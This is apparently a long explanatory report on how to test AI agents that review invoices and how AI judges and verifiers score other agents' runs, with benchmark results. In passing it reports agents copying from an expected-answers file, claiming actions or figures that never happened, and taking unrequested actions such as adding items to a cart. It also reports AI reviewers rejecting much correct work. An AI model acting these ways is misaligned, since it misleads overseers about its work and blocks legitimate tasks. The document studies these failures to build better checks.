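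Sometimes the amounts agree but another field shows a problem. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), an agent finds that a $45,000 invoice matches its purchase order and treats the check as complete, even though the order shows that the purchasing department's approval is still pending. The agent had followed outdated instructions that required this approval only at $50,000 and above, but the company had lowered the limit to $25,000. Planting a fault like this tests the written instructions as well as the agent.

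The tester must also decide which record counts when two disagree. *JobBench* (2026) includes a task of matching sales orders across scanned order forms, a customer database and the company's entry records, with a fixed rule that the forms override the database and the database overrides the entry records. If the invoice company has no such rule, the clerk has probably been applying one of her own.

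Faults that add something are easy to forget when building test cases. The graders in Abrich's study rejected nearly every run where he had planted missing or wrong work, and the nine they passed were harmless because the field he had skipped already held the right value. But one grader passed runs with a duplicate payment request, and the other passed all 36 runs with a field filled in that nobody had asked for. He wrote these changes after reading the graders' code, so the contrast partly reflects where he looked. In the invoice step, the equivalent fault is a second invoice for the same delivery. Every line matches the order and the warehouse records, so the reviewer can catch it only by checking whether the company has already paid.

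### Sound invoices that look wrong

A correct invoice may list "2 pallets" where the order says "96 boxes", or come from a supplier that changed its name after a merger. Its total may also be lower than the order amount because of a deposit. *Anchor* (2026), a set of test tasks in business software, includes a check that an invoice equals the order amount minus any deposit. An agent that only compares totals would stop an invoice reduced by a deposit.

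AI reviewers tend to reject too much correct work. The models in *RTLReviewBench* rejected about 22% of the correct chip designs. Invoices are simpler, but an agent with the same rejection rate would stop 2,156 sound invoices a month, while the clerk stops 98.

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in programs that 19 models wrote to check solutions. The programs rejected 79–96% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21–70% of the valid ones. Most of the wrong rejections the study analysed came from programs that rejected every solution they were given for a task. A test containing only invalid solutions would have given those programs a perfect score.

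Their remedy is to try the test on deliberately useless reviewers before using it on real ones. In the invoice step, one would approve everything, another would stop everything, and a third would approve only invoices in the standard layout with exactly matching words. If any of them scores well, the test lacks the cases that would expose it.

Most of the sound invoices should be ordinary ones drawn at random, because the tester needs many of them to estimate the false alarm rate. When Mohammadi let his model see and check every step, it flagged none of 100 sound runs, but its true false alarm rate could still have been as high as 3.6%. At that rate, the invoice company would get about 350 false alarms a month. The tester should leave the odd invoices out when estimating the rate, because the test contains far more of them than a normal month does.

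### Cases that the reviewer should refer

The tester can create cases for referral by removing the delivery record, adding a second record that contradicts it, or using a scan with an illegible quantity. The tester should confirm that the clerk couldn't settle the case using the same three programs.

An agent may guess when it has no evidence. In *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined a system in which AI judges assessed single steps from other agents' records. The software that prepared the records had dropped the agents' actions, so 53 of the 60 steps were blank. When asked whether a step was wrong, the judges could answer "yes", "no" or "cannot decide", and each judge answered twice.

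A set-up with Claude Opus 5 declined to decide at least once on every blank step. The other four sometimes declined, but they also flagged errors in 7 to 20 of the 26 blank steps that contained one, and in 7 to 22 of the 27 that were correct. Comparing verdicts with the right answers therefore isn't enough, because it would have counted up to 20 guesses per set-up as detected errors. The set-ups differed in more than the model, so these results don't show that Claude Opus 5 is the more careful one.

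If the agent approves an invoice with no delivery record, the tester can't call that a false pass, because nobody knows whether the goods came. He counts it separately as an unsupported pass. The company's test set might then look like this, with the exact numbers depending on how precise the results need to be:

| Group | Cases | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults, 40 of each of the five types | 200 | Stop |
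| The same invoices before the change | 200 | Pass |
| Real faults from disputes, audits and double review | 60 | Stop |
| Ordinary sound invoices, drawn at random | 1,000 | Pass |
| Sound invoices that look wrong | 100 | Pass |
| Invoices that the records can't settle | 60 | Refer |

More than one in seven invoices in this test set is faulty, compared with one in fifty among those the clerk handles. A person would work differently with faults this common, but an agent that starts afresh with each invoice can't notice how common they are. If the agent remembers earlier invoices, the tester has to spread the faults out, as he did for the clerk.

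### A copy of the programs that can be reset

The agent needs working copies of the three programs, cut off from the bank and from suppliers' mailboxes. The tester loads the records he saved while measuring the clerk and restores them after every run. Otherwise the first run could leave the invoice marked "approved", and the second would start with the answer on the screen.

A restored copy can still differ in small ways. Abrich had to set aside 27 pairs of runs because one benchmark assigned a new serial number each time, so the two runs in a pair no longer matched. An easy way to find such differences is to restore the records twice and compare the databases before any agent uses them.

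The copy should also feed invoices to the agent the way the real system will. Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to find absurd statements they had planted in documents for *When Auditors Fabricate*. It found 50% of them when given one document at a time and 60% in small batches, but only 2.8% in large batches. It also reported absurdities that weren't in any document, such as a "telepathic squirrel". If a company tests one invoice per run but later sends two hundred at once to save money, its test won't show how well the agent reviews batches of that size.

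### Keeping the cases secret

People who write the agent's instructions will adjust them until the agent does well on the cases they can see. They need some invoices to practise on, but someone else should keep the final test cases.

Practice scores can greatly overstate how much an agent has improved. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had AI models build agents for business tasks, including reviewing supplier invoices against contracts and company policy. The models could write their own tests and use them to improve their agents, but the researchers kept the final test cases hidden. In the Claude Opus 4.8 builds they analysed, scores rose by an average of 16.9 points on the model's own test but only 3.2 on the hidden test. In the single improvement step they traced on the invoice task, the score on the model's own test rose by 54.9 points and the hidden score didn't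 change. The models' tests were small, with a median of 7.5 cases, so a human team with a few hundred practice invoices should do better.

Srivastava and colleagues also withheld all examples of several fault types, so a builder had to ask the simulated customer about them. The invoice company can similarly leave one fault type out of the practice set but keep it in the specification. If the agent catches that type in the final test, it is probably applying the specification rather than imitating examples.

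The model's developer shouldn't have the cases either, because they could end up in the next version's training data. A study by He and colleagues used financial documents published after its models' training data ended, and the company can do the same with recent invoices. If the agent runs on the developer's servers, every test sends the invoices there, so the contract has to exclude them from training. The list of correct verdicts never needs to leave the company, and it must not be on the test machine. Shi and colleagues caught an agent opening the file of expected answers and copying from it into two financial risk reports.

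The secret results become less useful each time someone looks at them. If the team changes the instructions after every final test, that test gradually becomes another practice set, and the tester needs new cases.

### Why accuracy and kappa can choose the wrong reviewer

Suppose the tester compares an agent with a clerk who is somewhat better than the one in the baseline. The clerk stops 90% of faulty invoices and 1% of sound ones, while the agent stops 80% and 0.5%. In a month with 200 faulty and 9,800 sound invoices, the clerk makes 20 false passes and 98 false alarms, or 118 errors. The agent makes 40 false passes and 49 false alarms, or 89 errors.

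The agent therefore has the higher accuracy, 99.1% against 98.8%, although it lets through twice as many faulty invoices. Sound invoices are so common that its false alarm rate, half a percentage point lower, raises accuracy more than its detection rate, ten points lower, reduces it.

Cohen's kappa is a common alternative because it removes the agreement that would arise by chance. With *p*ₒ as the observed agreement and *p*ₑ as the agreement expected by chance,

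κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here the two "raters" are the reviewer and the truth. The clerk agrees with the truth on 98.82% of the invoices. She stops 278 invoices, or 2.78%, and 2% of all invoices are faulty, so *p*ₑ = 0.02 × 0.0278 + 0.98 × 0.9722, or about 0.953. Her kappa is about 0.75. The same calculation gives about 0.78 for the agent, so the agent scores higher on kappa too.

With the company's costs of €480 for a false pass and €20 for a false alarm, the order reverses:

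| Reviewer | False passes | False alarms | Accuracy | Kappa | Monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 20 | 98 | 98.8% | 0.75 | €11,560 |
| Agent | 40 | 49 | 99.1% | 0.78 | €20,180 |
| Approving everything | 200 | 0 | 98.0% | 0 | €96,000 |

The agent's errors cost €8,620 more a month than the clerk's, before counting wages and the agent's running costs. The agent makes 20 more false passes and 49 fewer false alarms, so its errors would be cheaper only if a false pass cost less than 2.45 times as much as a false alarm. For this company, a false pass costs 24 times as much, so the ranking hardly depends on the exact prices.

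Accuracy and kappa also depend on the mix of cases in the test. If half the invoices were faulty, the same clerk would have an accuracy of 94.5% and a kappa of 0.89, and the same agent about 90% and 0.80. The clerk would now score higher on both measures.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend a measure that doesn't have this problem. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of sound cases that the reviewer passes. In their example with two AI judges and 1,000 cases, 83 of them violations, one judge missed 20 violations and the other missed 36. The judge that missed 20 had the higher balanced accuracy, but the other scored higher on accuracy and the popular F1 score because it raised 64 fewer false alarms.

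In the invoice example, the clerk has the higher balanced accuracy, 94.5% to about 90%. Balanced accuracy is useful when nobody knows what the errors cost, but this company does know, and the measure weights the two kinds of error without regard to their cost. With 49 sound invoices for every faulty one, it treats one false pass as being as bad as 49 false alarms, about twice the company's real ratio. A reviewer that stops 95% of the faulty invoices and 4% of the sound ones would score 95.5%, better than the clerk, but its errors would cost €12,640, more than hers.

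He and colleagues' results show that a single score can hide differences in the mistakes reviewers make. The F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of reported errors that are real, was 63.6% for people and 48.3% for GPT-4o overall. Yet GPT-4o found 57% of the errors that needed reasoning, while people found 44%. Only 28% of GPT-4o's reports of such errors were right, compared with 85% of people's. A company that can dismiss a false report in seconds might reasonably prefer GPT-4o's extra false reports to the extra errors that people missed.

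### What to report

The tester reports the detection rate for each type of fault, as the specification requires. The test set has 40 planted faults of each of the five types, so an agent that misses every case of double billing (a second invoice for the same delivery) but catches all the other planted faults still scores 80% overall. Double billing may be rare now, but a dishonest supplier who discovers the gap can exploit it every month. The tester reports the 60 real faults on a separate line.

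The tester calculates the false alarm rate from the 1,000 ordinary invoices and reports the odd-looking ones separately. A run that ends without a verdict stays in the total and counts as neither a pass nor a stop. If the tester dropped such runs, an agent that got stuck on every long invoice would look better than it is.

Referrals need separate counts for faulty, sound and undecidable invoices. Suppose the agent in the example starts referring 400 of the invoices it would have approved, including 25 of its 40 false passes. Its detection rate stays at 80% because it doesn't stop any more invoices than before. But its monthly loss, including €12 per referral, falls from €20,180 to €12,980, close to the clerk's. A useless agent can also avoid every error by referring everything, which costs €120,000 a month, more than approving everything.

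The tester calculates the loss by applying the measured rates to a normal month's invoices. He can't just add up the errors in the test, because it contains far too many faulty cases. The planted faults also give each type of fault equal weight, so he has to weight the types by how often they occur in practice. If he knows the amounts involved, he can use the actual overpayment in each case instead of the €480 average, which shows whether the agent mostly misses the expensive ones.

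Finally, the tester checks whether what was on the screen supports the verdict. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) counts detected faults and correct verdicts separately because a correct verdict can cite a defect other than the planted one. *AppSci-Bench* likewise gives a fifth of the score on its invoice task for naming the right type of fault and another fifth for the stated reason.

The specification already requires the agent to name the faulty line and the two conflicting values when it stops an invoice. A program can compare these with the planted fault and look for both values in the screenshots. If the agent cites something else, the tester checks the original invoice before marking the reason as wrong, since the agent may have found a real fault that everyone missed. For a pass, the run record must show all three records, down to the last line of the invoice. An approval without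 that evidence counts as an unsupported pass even if the invoice was sound, because the agent would also have approved it with a surcharge on the line it never saw.

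## Automated review of what other agents did

The invoice test alone produces 1,620 run records that someone has to review. Developers of interface agents do the same work on a larger scale, because they must know which attempts succeeded before they can compare agents or train better ones. People can judge this from the screenshots, but this takes time and money, so developers increasingly use AI models, which papers call judges or verifiers. This is probably the best-measured case of a model replacing a human who reviews evidence on a screen. In this section, a false pass is a failed run that the judge accepts, and a false alarm is a successful run that it rejects.

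Newer judges are usually compared with two older ones. The WebVoyager judge is a model that receives the screenshots and the agent's final answer, but not its actions, and decides whether the task succeeded. WebJudge first extracts the key points of the task, then selects up to five relevant screenshots and reviews them with the full list of actions. It ignores the final answer because agents sometimes claim things that never happened.

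*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate design called the Universal Verifier. Microsoft Research built it with a co-author from Browserbase, which provides browsers for AI agents.

### How the Universal Verifier works

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon. The verifier first writes a list of criteria based only on the task, each worth a number of points. An earlier version wrote and scored the criteria in a single step and tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met.

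Another early problem was criteria that the task didn't call for. One task was to find a concert on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify. The old criteria also required ticket prices and links, so a run that had completed the task got 5 of 9 points and failed. Without the extra criteria, it got 5 of 6 and passed. The scoring also must not penalize the same mistake twice. An agent that had to find the band member with the longest surname picked Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. It lost points for that choice, but not for the next step, in which it correctly looked up Timberlake's net worth.

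Next, a model scores every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion. In the face wash run, one screenshot from the middle scored 10 for identifying the product and 0 for the purchase. The verifier keeps the best few screenshots for each criterion, whereas WebJudge keeps the best few overall. The verifier is therefore more likely to keep evidence that appeared only once, early in a long run.

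A model then examines the selected screenshots and notes what each one shows about its criterion. At this stage the verifier also drops criteria that turned out not to apply, such as reporting the price of a window seat on a flight that doesn't exist.

The verifier first scores the run using only the text of the agent's actions, then scores it again with the screenshots, which take precedence over the agent's claims. A difference between the two scores often means that the agent made something up or misread the screen. In the face wash run, the agent lost a point for writing "Caron" where the screen showed "Cardon". Another agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a score by 6.2%, but the figure in the abstract it had open was 2.8%.

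A separate step checks for side effects that the user didn't request. One agent was asked to compare shipping options for a car part, but it also put the part in the shopping cart. Criteria written in advance can't anticipate every such action.

Finally, the verifier decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done and sorts any errors into categories. The whole procedure took 65 model calls for a run with 47 screenshots and three criteria.

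### Why process and outcome get separate scores

The process score measures how well the agent worked, and the outcome score is a yes or no on whether the user got what they wanted. With *A* as the set of criteria that apply to the run,

process score = (points earned on *A*) / (points available on *A*).

The two scores differ mainly when something outside the agent's control stops it. If an agent chooses the right product, reaches a login page it has no password for and reports this clearly, it gets full process points, but the outcome is scored as a failure. With only one score, the verifier would have to either mark the agent down for the login page or credit it with a purchase that never happened.

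For the invoice agent, the equivalent is a warehouse program that won't load. If the agent reports this and refers the invoice, it has worked correctly even though the invoice still has no final verdict. In the reverse case, the unsupported pass, the agent approves a sound invoice without opening the delivery record. The Universal Verifier isn't designed to catch this, because it generally accepts a correct result reached by another route. That is reasonable for the face wash task, but for invoices the company would have to add its own evidence rule for passes as a mandatory criterion.

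People also find process harder to judge. When two annotators reviewed the same runs independently, they agreed on 79.6% of outcomes and 72.8% of processes.

### Results on CUAVerifierBench

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on CUAVerifierBench, two sets of runs with human labels for both process and outcome. In-house experts labelled the 140 runs in the first set, and annotators hired through Browserbase labelled the 106 in the second. All runs came from Fara-7B, a small web agent from Microsoft. The table shows the outcome results, with the first set before the slash and the second after it.

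| Judge | Model | False passes | False alarms | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge | GPT-4o (original) | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% | 0.31 / 0.13 |
| WebVoyager judge | GPT-5.2 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% | 0.43 / 0.36 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini (original) | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% | 0.44 / 0.26 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% | 0.33 / 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% | 0.64 / 0.58 |

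The Universal Verifier rarely accepts a failed run, but it rejects nearly a third of the successful ones. If an agent completed 900 of 1,000 tasks, the verifier would accept between one and eight of the 100 failures and reject almost 300 of the successes. These error rates are acceptable for choosing training examples, where losing a good run does little harm. But a person who had to recheck every rejected run would spend about three quarters of that work on successful ones.

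Giving the older judges a newer model made them stricter. Their false passes fell on both sets, but their false alarms rose, and WebJudge's kappa on the first set dropped. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design, but their other experiments only partly support this. When they ran it entirely on GPT-4o, its kappa on the first set was 0.53, well above the WebVoyager judge's 0.31 with the same model. But it accepted 36% of the failed runs, so the near-zero rate in the table also depends on GPT-5.2. The false-pass rate didn't fall steadily with newer models. It was 17% with GPT-5.1, zero with GPT-5.2 in that experiment and about 7% with GPT-5.4, so anyone who changes the model has to measure the errors again.

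The results on the first set are probably too favourable, because the developer used the same 140 runs to improve the verifier over 32 experiments. Kappa also varied by chance, between 0.64 and 0.71, even when the instructions stayed the same.

An agent's measured success rate can depend heavily on which judge scores it. On the WebVoyager benchmark, Fara-7B completed 74.6% of the tasks according to the original judge, but only 37.9% according to the Universal Verifier. The original judge's figure is clearly too high. The Universal Verifier's is probably too low, given how many successes it rejects.

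### Does the verifier agree with people as well as they agree with each other?

Rosset and colleagues claim that their automated reviewer agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. On the second set, its kappa with the human labels was 0.58, while the kappa between pairs of people was 0.53 to 0.57.

In its developers' own test on 300 tasks, the WebVoyager judge similarly agreed with people as much as people agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.70. In the tests above, its kappa was 0.31 and 0.13. A finding of human-level agreement may therefore hold only for the runs, agent and labels in that test.

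Human agreement is also a weak standard here. The two annotators disagreed about the outcome of one run in five, so at least one of them was wrong in each of those cases. A company that wants to rely on the verdicts would want a more reliable reviewer.

The bigger problem is how the study produced the labels. The annotators first judged each run without seeing the verifier's verdict. They then read its verdict and reasoning and could change their minds. The headline kappa of 0.58 uses the second round of labels. With the first round, the verifier's kappa was 0.39, clearly below the 0.57 between people at that stage. The published rates for one comparison of the two rounds imply these counts:

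| Human labels | Successful runs according to people | Of these, accepted by the verifier | Failed runs accepted by the verifier | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the verifier's reasoning | 29 | 11 | 4 | 0.39 |
| After seeing it | 17 | 11 | 4 | 0.63 |

The verifier accepted 15 runs in both rows. Its false alarm rate fell from 62% to 35% only because people no longer counted 12 of the runs as successes. (The headline 0.58 is an average over three runs of the verifier, which presumably explains why it differs from 0.63.)

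Annotators changed 16.6% of their outcome judgements, and 33 of the 34 changes were towards the verifier's verdict. Some of these changes clearly corrected mistakes. One annotator had accepted a run in which the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met certain conditions. The verifier flagged a cheaper one visible in the filtered results. In another run, the agent listed a UPS pick-up point's services, which none of the screenshots showed, and the annotator had assumed they were right because they sounded normal.

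But people may also defer to a detailed explanation. Measuring this would have required showing annotators some wrong verdicts with plausible reasons and counting how many they accepted. Without such a test, nobody can say how many of the 34 changes were improvements. The invoice company avoids the problem if the person who settles disagreements doesn't know which verdict is the agent's.

The doubtful labels affect the older judges too. If some of the 12 runs were actually successes, judges were right to accept them, but the results table lists those decisions as false passes. The WebVoyager judge and WebJudge may therefore be somewhat better on the second set than they appear.

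Expert labels can also differ between studies. Rosset and colleagues report that no AI judge tested on AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,302 web runs with expert labels, had a precision above 70%, meaning that at least 30% of the runs each judge accepted were labelled failures. One of their experts then rechecked 30 runs that the collection's experts had labelled successful, and rejected eight. In one of the rejected runs, the task was to find the item pictured with a desktop screenshot, and the agent had chosen one with a mobile screenshot. Much of the disagreement seems to depend on how strictly people read the instruction.

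### Reading the record or checking the program

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated several models newer than the ones in these tests. The models judged 1,019 human-labeled runs, with a single call per run. Claude Opus 4.8 was right on 89.7% of the runs and GPT-5.5 on 89.5%, but on the 284 hardest runs their accuracy was only 69.7% and 67.3%.

A closer reading of the record helps with hard cases. Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model, got 57.0% of them right in a single call and 70.4% when it could choose which screenshots to enlarge and search for signs that each requirement of the task had or hadn't been met. But a record may lack the evidence, as when a document looks correct on the screen but the agent never saved it. In a set of recorded web runs, the same method couldn't settle 23% of the cases and fell back on the verdict the model had given in a single call before the search.

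A verifier with access to the program can check the agent's work by opening the saved document. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that starts with the evidence that is easiest to check. It reads the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions, and gives a verdict if these are clear enough. Otherwise it looks at earlier screenshots. If those don't settle the matter either, it runs commands or operates the programs itself.

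One test compared the interactive verifier with judges that only read the record, using 361 OSWorld tasks attempted by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The best of those judges saw the full list of actions and the last 15 screenshots, and it was right on 84.7% of the runs. The interactive verifier, using the same model, was right on 92.9%. The published figures imply that false passes fell from about 24% with that judge to about 11% with the verifier. Two people had rechecked every run that OSWorld's own scoring programs had marked as a failure, and they agreed that 34 of these were successes. In one of them, the agent had named a photo "Mount Huashan.jpg", a spelling that wasn't on the program's list.

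Sun and colleagues similarly compared two judges on phones, ordinary desktops and scientific software. One saw only the task and the final screenshot, while the other could inspect the machine and decline to give a verdict.

| Test | False passes, screenshot / live check | Successes accepted, screenshot / live check | Undecided after live check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 15.4% / 7.7% | 69.7% / 87.9% | 18% |
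| OSWorld (desktop) | 27.9% / 13.9% | 75.0% / 71.3% | 22% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% / 5.4% | 60.0% / 60.0% | 30% |

The study counts undecided runs as rejections, so false passes may have fallen partly because the live check was cautious. On phones, the live check also accepted many more of the successful runs, which caution can't explain. The comparison still favors the live check, because a judge that sees one screenshot has much less information than WebJudge, so the results of Cui and colleagues are better evidence.

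In one phone run, the task was to record a single video. The agent recorded three clips and reported success, and the screenshot judge also marked the run as successful. The live check found all three files in the phone's storage.

The studies differ on which kind of access matters most. When Cui and colleagues took away the verifier's ability to click and type in applications, its agreement with OSWorld's scoring programs fell from 83.1% to 79.4%. Taking away commands and code reduced it only to 82.0%. On phones, Sun and colleagues found that a verifier limited to the screen left 55% of runs undecided, compared with 18% when it could also access files and databases. It accepted three of 41 failed runs in both cases. The most useful kind of access probably depends on where the evidence is. For the invoice step, the screens contain nearly all of it, but a database query could confirm that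 clicking "Stop" blocked the payment.

Access doesn't help much if the verifier checks the wrong things. Another paper titled *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), unrelated to the first, splits the work between two models. One decides what to check and when to stop, and the other operates the program. Without special training, deciding models ranging from a small open one to GPT-5.4 judged the outcome correctly in 68% to 70% of cases, averaged over three benchmarks. In one example, the task was to put notes on every slide of a presentation. GPT-5.4 had the other model compare all the slides, and the check never reached a verdict. A small model trained for this work had it look for a slide without notes, and finding one showed that the task had failed.

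The trained model averaged 74.1%. On OSWorld, it judged 74.1% of the runs correctly from the record alone and 82.0% when it could request up to two rounds of live checks. GPT-5.4 reached 81.9% on OSWorld without training, so the trained model's advantage over this larger model came almost entirely from the phone and web tests.

The trained model's requests were also more specific. When it needed to check whether a presentation setting was off, it named the menu containing the setting, and the second model found it in two steps. When a request named only the setting, the second model took nine steps and never found it. Similar detail should help an invoice agent, whose instructions can state which program shows each kind of fault.

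Live checking can also change what it is supposed to inspect. For this reason, Wang and colleagues rebuild the environment for every verification attempt. Sun and colleagues allow only a fixed list of read-only commands and compare the relevant files before and after the check. Cui and colleagues rely mainly on instructions and a second model that screens the actions, and recommend restricted permissions for real use. A verifier for the invoice step should therefore have an account that can open records but can't approve or stop anything.

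A reviewing agent would still need the run record. It can use the live programs to check whether an approved invoice was faulty, but if the invoice was sound, they won't show whether the agent under review looked at the delivery record before approving it.

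## Agents that test software through its interface

Software testers have to gather their own evidence, unlike an agent that judges run records. In acceptance testing, for example, a tester uses a new version of a company's web shop as a customer would and decides whether the company can accept it for release. Suppose the new version drops a customer's discount whenever she changes her delivery address. The tester has to get to the checkout, enter a discount code, change the address and notice that the total has gone up. He then has to report this as a fault in the shop rather than assume he mistyped something.

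Unlike the invoice clerk, whose faults are already in the records, a software tester has to provoke them. The two jobs are otherwise much alike, and the extra stages in software testing make it easier to see where an agent goes wrong.

### Reaching, triggering and detecting a fault

*GUITestScape* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 61 real Android apps with 508 known faults collected from public bug reports. About half are display faults, which are visible in a single screenshot. For example, one menu option in a recipe app appears as a row of placeholder squares. The rest are interaction faults, which appear only after the user does something. For example, setting the news to Chinese in a stock market app changes the language indicator from EN to ZH, but the articles stay in English.

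The agents had no script to follow, which testers call exploratory testing. Each agent received an ordinary task, such as opening a settings page, that led towards a fault without mentioning it. The researchers restored the app's data and settings before every run, then scored three stages:

- The agent reaches the fault if it gets to the situation in which the fault can occur.
- It triggers the fault if it performs the action that makes the fault appear. This stage applies only to interaction faults.
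- It detects the fault if it recognises the problem and reports it.

A tester can divide the invoice agent's false passes in a similar way. If the agent approved an invoice for 100 chairs without opening the delivery record, it never reached the fault, and clearer instructions might help. If it had the record open, showing 80 chairs, and still approved the invoice, it failed to detect the fault, and telling it again to open the record would not help.

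### Recall, precision and F1

Studies of these agents mostly report recall, which is the detection rate, and F1, which combines it with precision, the share of fault reports that are right. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUITester*, an earlier study by an overlapping team, count recall and precision by task, and combine them as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose an agent works on 100 tasks with one fault each. It reports a fault in 50 of them, and 40 of the reports are right. Its recall is 40%, its precision 80% and its F1 about 53%.

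Every task in both studies leads to a known fault, so the results don't give a false alarm rate, which is how often an agent would report faults in software that has none.

### Results by model

A revision of *GUITestScape* includes two models from September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The table shows the share of faults that each system reached, triggered and detected in a single run. Display faults count as triggered once the agent reaches them.

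| System | Reached | Triggered | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.5% | 88.5% | 57.0% |
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 94.9% | 86.4% | 54.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.6% | 82.3% | 47.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.9% | 75.6% | 45.3% |
| Claude Code with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.8% | 82.3% | 42.5% |
| Seed-1.8 | 88.4% | 80.3% | 40.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.7% | 66.1% | 36.4% |
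| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 89.7% | 80.4% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 79.1% | 68.3% | 23.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 68.1% | 54.9% | 7.5% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 70.1% | 59.5% | 4.1% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 31.7% | 26.0% | 3.9% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 25.6% | 20.7% | 1.2% |

Claude Opus 5.5 triggered 82% of the faults but correctly reported only 47%. The last four systems are small models trained to operate interfaces. One of them, MAI-UI-8B, triggered more than half of the faults but reported only one in 25, so how well a model operates an app is a poor guide to how well it reports faults.

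Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex surround a model with software, often called a harness, that gives it tools and keeps track of earlier steps. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra detected nine or ten percentage points more faults with a harness than without one, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash detected over sixteen points more. Chen and colleagues' examples suggest why. Claude Opus 5.5 on its own reported a display fault while a page was still loading, but in Claude Code it waited and looked again. On its own, it also reported a navigation fault after misclicking and opening the wrong post. In Claude Code, it repeated the click and saw that the app worked.

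The judgement still depends on the model, though. In another example, an agent had to install a game. Claude Code checked the download list whether it was running DeepSeek or Claude. DeepSeek accepted an unrelated download as proof of success, while Claude noticed that it was the wrong one.

The order at the top of the table is less certain than it looks. Claude Code's published score is 57.0%, but its results for the five types of fault, weighted by the number of faults of each type, give about 54.5%, the same as Codex. GPT-6 Astra's percentages without Codex fit a total of 455 faults rather than 508, so that comparison is also rough. Neither problem affects the large gap between triggering and detecting faults.

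Recall and F1 imply a precision of about 79% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 76% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with about 63% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the most capable models didn't get their results by reporting everything.

#### The faults that agents miss most

Agents did worst when an action seemed to work but had the wrong result, as with the news that stayed in English. Claude Opus 5.5 detected 45% of these faults and GPT-6 Astra 29%. All 13 systems had a higher F1 on faults in which the app goes to the wrong screen. An agent can see that kind of fault immediately after a click, but to notice a wrong result, it has to remember what it asked for and compare that with what it finds later, perhaps on another screen.

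Among the display faults, 11 of the 13 systems did better on broken content than on bad layout. Garbled text looks wrong in any app, but a slightly oversized icon is noticeable only by comparison with the other icons, and some designers might have wanted it that size.

The invoice faults that span several programs are closer to the first group, because the agent must remember a quantity from the invoice when it checks the delivery record. They may still be easier to find than app faults, since the specification tells the agent which two values to compare.

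#### What the newest models have not been tested on

*GUITestScape* covers only Android apps, so it doesn't show how Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra would perform on web or desktop programs such as the invoice company's. It also doesn't include the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

More importantly for the question of replacing reviewers, the study compares the agents with one another, not with human testers on the same tasks. It therefore doesn't show whether a detection rate of 57% is better or worse than an experienced tester would achieve in the same time. The faults come from bug reports, so people did find all of them at some point, but that may have taken thousands of users and many months. The reports also leave out any faults that everyone missed.

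### Agreement with human testers

An AI evaluator called GUIJudge produced the scores in the table. It uses written criteria for correct behaviour in each scenario. For each criterion, it selects the part of the run where the criterion applies, checks whether the app violated it, and then checks whether the agent's report describes that violation.

To validate GUIJudge, two people with experience in Android testing independently labelled a set of runs. They agreed on 98.5% of the labels for reaching (kappa 0.95), 97.0% for triggering (0.94) and 95.1% for detecting (0.90), and settled disagreements by discussion. They never saw GUIJudge's verdicts, which avoids the problem with the Universal Verifier's test, where annotators changed their labels after reading the verifier's reasons.

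The published percentages imply 202 runs. According to the people, the agent had detected the fault in 104 of them. GUIJudge marked 101 of these as detections, along with 10 of the other 98. That gives a kappa of about 0.87 between GUIJudge and the people, a little below the 0.90 between the two people.

Chen and colleagues also removed the relevant evidence from the runs but left the agents' reports in place. GUIJudge then credited no detections, so a plausible report alone was not enough. Its verdicts do depend somewhat on the underlying model. It recognised 97.1% of the detections with Claude Opus 4.6, the model it normally uses, and 87.5% with Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller local model.

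These figures are much better than those for most judges of ordinary tasks, probably in part because the evaluator and the annotators worked from the same written criteria and so had less room to disagree about what the app should have done.

### What a separate judging component adds

*GUITester* (Gao et al., January 2026) tested older and mostly small models, so its absolute numbers are out of date. Its design is still interesting because it separates operating the app from judging it.

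One benchmark has 143 tasks that lead to 26 real faults in 12 Android apps. The researchers told ordinary interface agents to act as test engineers and gave them a checklist of typical faults. The best agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, found the fault in 16.7% of the tasks, and GUI-Owl-7B found none. Some agents worked around an unresponsive button or clicked it repeatedly until the run ended, and others treated the fault as their own mistake.

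GUITester divides the work between four agents:

1. The planner splits the task into steps and adds small tests along the way, such as typing "@#$%" into a search box.
2. The executor, an ordinary interface agent, clicks and types.
3. The monitor looks at the screen after each action and stops the executor if something unexpected has happened. It doesn't decide whose fault it was.
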